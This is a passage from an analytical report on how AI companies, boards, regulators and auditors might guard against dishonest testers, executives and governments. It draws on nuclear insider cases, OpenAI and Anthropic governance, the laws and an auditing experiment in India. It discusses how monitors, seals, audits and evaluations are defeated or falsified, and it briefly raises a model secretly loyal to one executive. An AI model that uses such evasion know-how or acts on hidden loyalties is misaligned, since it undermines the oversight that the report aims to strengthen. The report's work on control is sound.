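When more than two people are involved, a dishonest participant can also tell different people different things. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals around a city who can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who then tell one another what they heard. A solution must ensure that all the loyal lieutenants do the same thing, and that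 they follow the commander's order if he is loyal.

Three generals cannot reliably coordinate if one is a traitor. Suppose a loyal commander tells both lieutenants to attack, and the treacherous lieutenant tells the other that he heard "retreat". The loyal lieutenant would have received the same two conflicting messages if the commander had been the traitor and had given the lieutenants opposite orders, so he cannot tell who is lying. If he always obeys the commander, a treacherous commander can send one lieutenant forward and the other back, but if he follows any other rule, he may disobey a loyal commander.

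With four generals and one traitor, the loyal lieutenants can compare reports and follow the majority. In general, coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, so more than two-thirds must be loyal. If orders carry signatures that nobody can forge, the loyal generals can reach agreement however many traitors there are, because a lieutenant who has to show the commander's signed order cannot invent a different one.

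An AI company could use such a procedure for its test records. If four independent teams each kept a copy of Alder-3's results and followed the procedure, one dishonest team could not persuade the safety reviewers and the board to accept different histories. However, this guarantee assumes that at most one team is dishonest. If one manager controls two of the four teams, both could be dishonest, and the company would need seven teams for the same protection.

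The guarantee also covers only agreement. Loyal generals can agree on an attack that gets their whole army killed. Lamport, Shostak and Pease wanted to prevent a few traitors from pushing the others into a bad plan, but they did not try to define what makes a plan bad. The four teams would accurately preserve a score of 15% that is misleading because the test allowed only one try. Deciding that the test should have allowed ten tries requires an understanding of biology, attackers and elicitation that no voting procedure can supply.

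### How controls fail in use

Bunn and Sagan deliberately looked for failures, so we can't use their cases to estimate how often personnel security works. The cases are useful for showing how measures that look sound on paper fail.

One reason is overconfidence. Organisations that think of their staff as an elite find it hard to imagine betrayal. Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, kept Sikh bodyguards in her inner circle after ordering an assault on Sikh separatists in 1984, partly because removing them would have damaged her political reputation, and two of them killed her. Managers can be just as overconfident about equipment. In a study of 120 types of tamper-indicating seal, researchers defeated every type without detection, in about five minutes on average. An AI company should expect that any single log, monitor or approval system can also be defeated, and use several that fail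 in different ways.

People also tire of false alarms. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a US site in Tennessee that stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several detectors, then hammered on the wall of the storage building for some time. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards no longer checked every alarm. A security team that had already investigated 150 innocent employees might likewise leave the next warning unchecked.

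Staff may also ignore security rules that are inconvenient. At a Russian nuclear institute, they switched off the more sensitive of two radiation monitors every Thursday because work next door kept setting it off. Any insider would have known that a theft was less likely to be detected that day. Bunn and Sagan advise managers to remove pointless rules, reward people for finding weaknesses, and have someone with a hacker's mindset look for ways around the system. They also warn against focusing only on prevention. Before the Fukushima accident, Japanese officials avoided realistic nuclear drills for fear of alarming the public. For an AI company, preparing for failure would include keeping clean copies of earlier models and practising how to withdraw a compromised one.

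Bunn and Sagan's hardest case to classify is Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute. In 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, infecting at least 22 people, five of whom died. Bunn and Sagan think the best available evidence points to Ivins, and that he probably wanted to revive interest in anthrax, which would have brought attention and money to his work on a vaccine. They think he did not mean to kill many people, since he could have killed far more.

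Doubts about Ivins's guilt remain because no court tested the evidence. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010. In 2011, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the spores came from. False alarms can also harm innocent employees. Investigators had spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government eventually cleared and compensated with a settlement worth $5.8 million.

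If the government was right about Ivins, checks for sympathy with terrorists would have missed him, because he had none. On its account, he was an expert who caused harm partly to prove that his field mattered. Someone who works on AI safety could have a similar motive for staging an incident, which is one reason to apply the two-person rule to safety staff too.

### What AI companies and the RAND security levels require

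AI security specialists usually describe protection on a five-level scale of increasingly capable attackers, introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* by the US research institute RAND (2024). Level 1 is enough against amateurs, and level 5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Insiders become a serious concern at level 3, which the talk *Security*, published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, associates with cybercrime syndicates and insider threats. The speaker guessed that most leading developers were around level 2 or 3, but the guess was not based on public data and the talk is undated.

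When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to technical know-how, they put formal insider-threat programmes at level 3 and government-standard vetting at levels 4 and 5. Gekker and colleagues think companies could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years, but that level 5 would take at least five years and active help from governments. Thiergart and colleagues are more hopeful and want developers to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The estimates by Gekker and colleagues call for some caution because Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers. They disclose this, and RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers.

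The companies have adopted parts of this. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 included two-party authorisation for access to model weights, although that same month it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers. OpenAI had said in 2024 that its internal access system could require several people to approve access to the weights. The level 5 draft lists OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief in its acknowledgements, but states that this does not necessarily mean they endorse it.

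These measures concentrate on theft. RAND limited its original levels to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and excluded protection against tampering, so a company could reach a high level and still let one person falsify an evaluation. The level 5 draft does cover the integrity of models and data, but it applies in full only to models that pass a capability threshold the company chooses. If a dishonest tester, or her manager, keeps Alder-3's score below that threshold, the strictest controls on insiders never apply.

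### When the managers are the dishonest party

Years before the nun reached the wall at Y-12, the Wackenhut Corporation, the contractor that guarded the site, cheated on its security tests. Managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target and how many attackers there would be. The managers also swapped in their best-prepared people and kept extra armed guards on standby. Several participants said that guards had also disabled the sensors that would have recorded them as shot. Wackenhut received "outstanding" ratings and $2.2 million in bonuses. The Department of Energy's inspector general, who did not work for Wackenhut, reported the cheating in 2004.

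The guards in that case had presumably passed background checks, and many of them colluded in the cheating. Neither the vetting nor the number of people involved prevented it, because the people in charge of the controls had organised it.

The managers of an AI company have similar powers. They decide which actions need two approvals, choose the approvers, grant exceptions and receive the insider-threat team's reports. Under the level 5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or a site security manager certifies the secure facilities. Dishonest leaders could also use the monitoring against safety staff who object. Anthropic recommends that monitoring extend to the chief executive, but this would help only if the people doing the monitoring did not report to that executive.

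The two-person rule still inconveniences a dishonest executive. If he wants Alder-3's score changed, he has to find two willing people instead of one, or order somebody to waive the rule, and any of them could later reveal what he did. But he can promote or dismiss them all, and if both approvers are afraid to refuse his order, *r* in the formula for two approvers moves towards 1.

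## What stops a company's leaders from weakening or ignoring the protocol?

An executive who can promote or dismiss both approvers still answers to the board of directors, which appoints and can remove the chief executive. But directors ordinarily act in the interests of shareholders, who may want a model released as much as the executive does. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to address this by giving much of the control over the board to a body with a duty to the company's mission.

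### OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control on terms OpenAI negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out most of the powers.

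Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, says this power is not exclusive. Someone else may therefore be able to dismiss a director whom the foundation wants to keep.

On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It does not explicitly mention safety, as Claims Journal (2026) pointed out, so a director who wanted an early release could argue, perhaps sincerely, that humanity benefits from having the model sooner.

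The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most useful power, which is to require extra safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. If the testers of the hypothetical Alder-3 reported a misleadingly low score, the committee could still hold the model back. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. However, the directors get most of that information from management. If nobody tells them how the testers got the score, the chair will receive the same misleading report they do.

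Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for two delays and had caused others by requesting more data. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he said there had been no pushback. His testimony is better evidence than any charter that the committee does something, but it comes from the committee's own chair and doesn't show what would happen if the leadership did push back. It is also unclear what the committee knew before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".

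The committee has few resources of its own. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the campaigner Tyler Whitmer, described it as four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of dedicated staff by September 2026. Without staff, such a committee can refuse to approve a release but can't rerun a biology test itself.

Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the restructuring. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director from outside the company's board. The agreement addresses the other nine's dual roles with annual training on their separate duties, which the company's compliance chief helps to provide. In *Personal statement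 on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also advised outsiders to judge developers by behaviour they can verify. By that standard, his appointment shouldn't reassure outsiders until the committee does something they can verify.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in October 2025 because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's two delays count against his claim, though nobody outside the company knows how long they lasted or whether management minded.

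California's attorney general provides some further protection. He must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, and he can hire experts at the foundation's expense. But he would have to go to court to stop the change, because the right to notice doesn't include a veto. He also accepted the restructuring while "expressly and solely relying upon" what OpenAI had told him.

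### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors. According to Anthropic, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors in consultation with it. Since 2023 the company has had to notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the business. It also briefs the trustees on safety.

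When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed that its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company called Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Buyers of ordinary shares will hold the other 49.9%. The trust will elect a majority of the board, and the founders' votes will decide the remaining seats. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to do so through the directors it elects.

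The trust's board majority may be weaker than it sounds. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a news aggregator's summary, the trust directly elects three of seven directors and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to the summary. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee. If the summary is accurate, the trust controls three seats and shares control of a fourth. If the other six directors split 3–3 over whether to replace the chief executive, the deciding vote would belong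 to a director approved by a committee that includes his sister.

A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, according to Anthropic's description in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic presented this as a failsafe against the trustees, which is reasonable, since trustees can be foolish or dishonest too. But *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on LessWrong, warned that such an agreement could easily leave the trust powerless in practice, even if its drafters meant well.

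The founders' voting control protects Anthropic's leaders from investors who think them too cautious. That protection may matter because the company has a strong financial reason to keep releasing products. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that its IPO filing reveals $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. However, the same control would protect the founders from investors who thought them reckless, which makes the founders' own good faith more important.

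| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The foundation's board | The trust for a majority of seats, with the founders' consent apparently needed for one of them |
| Who chooses the overseers | The foundation's existing directors | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
| How the overseers can stop a release | The safety committee can order it | The trust can replace directors, who can order it |
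| What the overseers learn | The committee's chair receives everything the company's directors receive | The trustees receive safety briefings and notice of some major decisions |

### The board that removed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors have used their greatest formal power once. On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Nobody seriously disputed their legal right to remove him.

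Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. They may have been loyal to Altman or appalled by the board's behavior, but many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, signed the letter. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four left the board.

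The participants still disagree about what the directors were reacting to. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which left the board unable to tell how well those processes were working. She also said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman replied that he significantly disagreed with her recollection. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of its material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

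The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI published a summary of its conclusions in March 2024. The reviewers found that the old board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown in trust, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They also found that concerns about product safety had not prompted the decision. This last finding conflicts with Toner's account less than it may seem to, because a director can distrust what a chief executive says about safety processes without thinking that any particular product is dangerous. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how the reviewers weighed her claims.

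The vote to remove Altman did not hold because the directors controlled neither the computing power nor the staff, and Microsoft was ready to hire both Altman and the people who could build the next model. The directors' silence made their position much worse, because employees had to choose between a leader they knew and four directors who would not explain their decision. A board that could show its staff evidence that a test result had been falsified might do considerably better.

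Sacking a popular chief executive is also about the most disruptive thing a board can do. A request to delay a model by three weeks threatens nobody's job and few people's shares, which may be why Kolter's committee met no resistance. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that the sacking nonetheless prompted OpenAI to seek a new structure. The company first proposed one in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. OpenAI dropped that plan after pressure from the two attorneys general, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

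### The power to amend

Leaders who control a protocol's text can weaken it without violating it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

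Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to study the most capable models and to influence the rules. Anthropic had hoped its policy would lead rivals and governments to adopt similar requirements, but governments had done less than it hoped. It also thought no company could reach the highest levels of security alone. It replaced the old pledge with promises of regular risk reports, a published safety roadmap, and outside review in some circumstances.

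Critics answered that a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and must have known that they might not follow. Every developer can also make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all accept it, none will stop. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, was sympathetic to some of the changes but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors earlier that month.

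Anthropic's argument about what a lone pause would achieve is fairly strong, but it is a weaker excuse for having made an unconditional promise, on which employees, customers and legislators may have relied. Still, the company announced the change and gave its reasons, so it did not act in bad faith as defined here.

A dishonest company could use the same procedure to publish a strict rule, gain goodwill, and amend the rule shortly before it became inconvenient. Under the version of the policy that 3.0 replaced, Anthropic's board approved amendments "in consultation with" the trust, so the trustees could object to a change but not block it. A stronger rule would require the consent of people whom the executives do not appoint, or would delay any loosening for, say, six months. Either requirement would stop a dishonest company from moving a threshold in the week that Alder-3 crossed it, and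 would still let honest companies correct their mistakes.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. The document is a page long and describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

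1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

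The design is a sensible safeguard against a dishonest tester or even a whole team, because people elsewhere examine their work. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose making a board committee on safety and security compulsory at AI start-ups. But nobody in the Accord's scheme supervises the committee, so how well it protects against dishonest leaders depends on how independent and well informed its members are.

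The Accord has no penalties or supervising agency and does not name the auditors, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Accord's measures might become law "over time", according to its text. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) compares the Accord to the voluntary commitments President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023.

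On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for the companies (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines help anyone check whether a company has announced an auditor, but not whether the auditor saw the right evidence. A company could also meet every deadline with a committee that asked no difficult questions.

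The Accord may still have some indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It is already investigating several AI developers for unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that advertised its compliance with the Accord while ignoring it would give the FTC a specific false claim to pursue.

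### What the law requires

Three laws go further than the Accord by attaching penalties to a developer's safety duties.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duty | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
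| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

There appears to be no public record of a fine under any of these provisions as of early December 2026. New York's law was not yet in force then, and the EU had been able to impose fines for only four months, so the absence of fines is little evidence of how strict the authorities will be.

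California's SB 53 makes previously voluntary safety frameworks partly binding on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must review their frameworks every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not following its own Preparedness Framework. The group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for a model so capable at hacking, and had therefore violated SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

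In May OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and the EU rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers and covers models in internal use. Under the newer framework, the company "may" seek outside input, and the rules apply largely to external releases. The newer framework does also cover harmful manipulation, and a company might have innocent reasons for keeping its legal duties separate from its ambitions. But if the state can punish a company only for breaking its written promises, the company's lawyers will advise it to promise less.

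SB 53's ban on false statements is harder to avoid through careful drafting. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about its compliance with its framework. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so the state can defeat the exemption by showing that a statement was unreasonable, without proving what an executive privately believed. This helps when the only evidence of motive is in the company's own messages.

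The EU's rules depend less on what the developer writes. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a company for supplying misleading information. In practice, developers mostly show compliance by following a code of practice under which they again write their own frameworks, so this difference will matter only if the Commission is willing to investigate beyond those frameworks and has enough skilled staff to do so.

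### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will follow a rule if cheating is a bad bet. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities detect and punish a violation, *F* the penalty, and *G* the extra profit from cheating. The penalty deters the company if

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose Alder-3's maker has a worldwide turnover of $40 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% is then $1.2 billion.

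| Profit from cheating | Chance of punishment needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| $120 million | More than 10% |
| $500 million | More than 42% |
| $1.2 billion or more | No chance is high enough |

If softening the biology test brings the launch forward by two months and earns an extra $500 million, the authorities must punish such violations more than 42% of the time to make them unprofitable. That rate is hard to reach because *p* depends on several steps succeeding. If regulators have a 40% chance of noticing the softened test and a 50% chance of then proving it, *p* is only 20%. The expected penalty is then $240 million, or $120 million if they typically impose half the maximum. Under SB 53, the penalty for a single violation is at most $1 million, so even certain punishment would barely reduce the $500 million gain.

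Besides being fined, the company could lose sales. If it earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU, an order to withdraw Alder-3 for three months could put up to $2.5 billion of sales at risk. A scandal might also drive away customers, investors and staff. These losses probably deter large companies more than the fines do, but, like fines, most of them happen only if somebody discovers the violation.

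Criminologists generally find that a likely punishment deters people better than a severe one. Volkswagen risked enormous penalties in the United States and still cheated on emissions tests for about nine years, presumably because the people involved did not expect anyone to test the cars on the road. An AI regulator might therefore deter more violations by hiring a few more competent inspectors than by raising the maximum fine.

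The formula also treats the company as one person, but an executive may collect a bonus for an early launch while the shareholders pay the fine years later, after he has left. A penalty on the executive himself would correct this. For example, an American court sentenced a Volkswagen manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years in prison, a penalty his employer could not take on for him. The fines in the three AI laws carry no prison term for individual executives.

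### When money is not the motive

Someone who believes that AI should replace humanity, or that his country will fall unless it builds the strongest model first, does not measure his gain in money. If he would give up $100 billion to get his way, a possible fine of $1.2 billion is small by comparison. In the formula, *G* is so large that no lawful penalty can make *p* × *F* exceed it.

Penalties are also less reliable against an executive who seeks personal power. If he hopes that a model secretly loyal to him will put him beyond the reach of the courts, he expects to be punished only if he fails. A harsher penalty makes failure worse but doesn't reduce what he would gain by succeeding, and it may even encourage him to make sure he succeeds.

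An ideologue may not mind a fine, but he will mind losing the job that gives him access to the model, because he needs that access to advance his cause. Most plans to weaken or ignore the protocol also need help from people with ordinary motives. The engineer who has to alter the test, the finance chief and the investors may all fear a fine or prison even if the leader doesn't. Penalties are therefore more effective against a leader who needs accomplices, and they become less effective as AI takes over the accomplices' work. If a leader can act alone, the authorities have to prevent the act, for instance by withholding approval for a release until someone else has verified the test.

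### If the state is the dishonest party

All of this assumes that the authorities want the protocol to work. A government that wanted a dangerous capability for itself could leave *p* at zero for a company that helped it and raise *p* for a company that refused, without changing the written fines or duties. It could also put pressure on a company through contracts. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military uses of Claude or lose a contract worth $200 million. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon argued that it should be free to use the model for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier should not decide which ones. This open disagreement is not evidence of bad faith, but a government with hidden aims would have the same leverage.

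The federal government is also trying to limit states' power to regulate AI. An executive order in December 2025 created a process to identify state AI laws to challenge, and in January 2026 the Department of Justice set up a task force solely to challenge them, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. The administration has been open about this too. It prefers light national rules, and many people in the industry sincerely think fifty sets of state rules would be unworkable.

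Several independent authorities are harder to capture than one. If California, New York and the EU each had a 20% chance of punishing a violation, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would act would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the US government overturned the two state laws, that chance would fall to 20%, and it would depend on an EU regulator that the US government could pressure by threatening tariffs.

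## When can outside auditors be relied on?

A regulator can't punish a company for weakening a safety test unless it learns of the change, and few regulators have the staff to find out alone. Governments and companies increasingly expect help from external auditors, who check a company's safety claims and practices against evidence or a standard and report to people who can't check for themselves.

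An audit can reveal more than an outside test. A tester who only queries Alder-3, the hypothetical model with the misleading biology score, learns how it answers her questions. An auditor can also read the records of the company's test, notice that the model had one try per question, and ask the staff why. To be useful, the auditor needs access to the records, the competence to see that one try is too few, enough independence to object, and freedom to publish the objection. An auditor who lacks any of these may do more harm than good, because the company can still announce that it has had an audit.

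The best evidence on independence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### An experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in its wastewater and chimneys, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

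*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the readings unreliable, even though the scheme had good safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

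Working with the regulator, the economists ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants by lot for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor the economists assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later, measuring the same pollutants in the same places.

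In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Towards the end of that year, the researchers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants did not know this might happen.

| | Old system | New system |
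|---|---|---|
| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits, compared with rechecks | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. The change was clearest for airborne particles. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of these readings were over the limit, but rechecks found that 59% were. The auditors had tended to report readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, which made a plant look legal without looking suspiciously clean. They still did this under the new system, but much less.

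Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The reform had evidently changed these firms' incentives rather than replaced dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The fall was mostly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

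The estimate for pollution is less secure than the one for false reports. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues also tested their reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered by itself. Duflo and colleagues warned that the reforms' effect might fade over time if, for example, the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

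### What carries over to AI

AI auditors face a similar conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes assessments that developers join voluntarily, under confidential contracts whose terms they can strongly influence. An assessor who embarrasses a developer may not get to see its next model. Assigning auditors, paying them from a common fund and rechecking their work would weaken the pressure to please developers, much as they did in Gujarat.

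The bonus for accuracy would be harder to copy in AI audits. Auditors measure particles in a chimney in set units against a legal limit, and a second team with the same instruments can repeat the measurement. Alder-3's company has to decide whether its model gives novices "meaningful" help with a biological weapon, and two honest experts may disagree about that. A bonus for matching a second team's result would reward auditors for using conventional methods, and it would penalise an auditor who found a new way to draw out a dangerous ability if the second team had missed it.

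AI also has far fewer auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised organisations assessing frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time staff in total, and METR had between 21 and 50 of them. Gujarat's regulator was also more willing to punish. In the year before the study, it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits.

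The most important difference is that the Gujarat reforms dealt with auditors who lied for the plants and did much less about plants that fooled honest auditors. A plant could, for example, run its cleaning equipment properly on the day of a visit, because both systems scheduled audit visits in advance and only the rechecks were unannounced.

Suppose a company is hiding something. A corrupt auditor always covers it up, while an honest auditor finds it some of the time. With illustrative figures, the secret survives the audit this often:

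| Chance that the auditor is corrupt | If an honest auditor finds 40% of secrets | If an honest auditor finds 80% of secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 10% | 64% | 28% |
| 0% | 60% | 20% |

Gujarat was closer to the right-hand column because an honest auditor with the right equipment could find most violations, so reforming the auditors' incentives was very valuable. An auditor who sees only what an AI developer chooses to provide is closer to the left-hand column, or worse, and would miss most secrets even if perfectly honest. Auditors need both independence and access, and at present the lack of access may be the greater obstacle.

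### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much confidence each audit can support. They define four levels of confidence, which differ in how much the auditors see and how much they have to take on trust.

| Level and duration | Main access | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment |
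| 2, moderate: months | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Sophisticated fraud, long-running concealment, undisclosed models |
| 3, high: several years | All models, training data, decisions and internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring, collusion among several parties, compromised hardware |
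| 4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Very tentative estimates put the cost of an audit at $300,000–600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. A $1 million audit would cost Alder-3's maker 0.0025% of its $40 billion turnover, so money should not be a serious obstacle.

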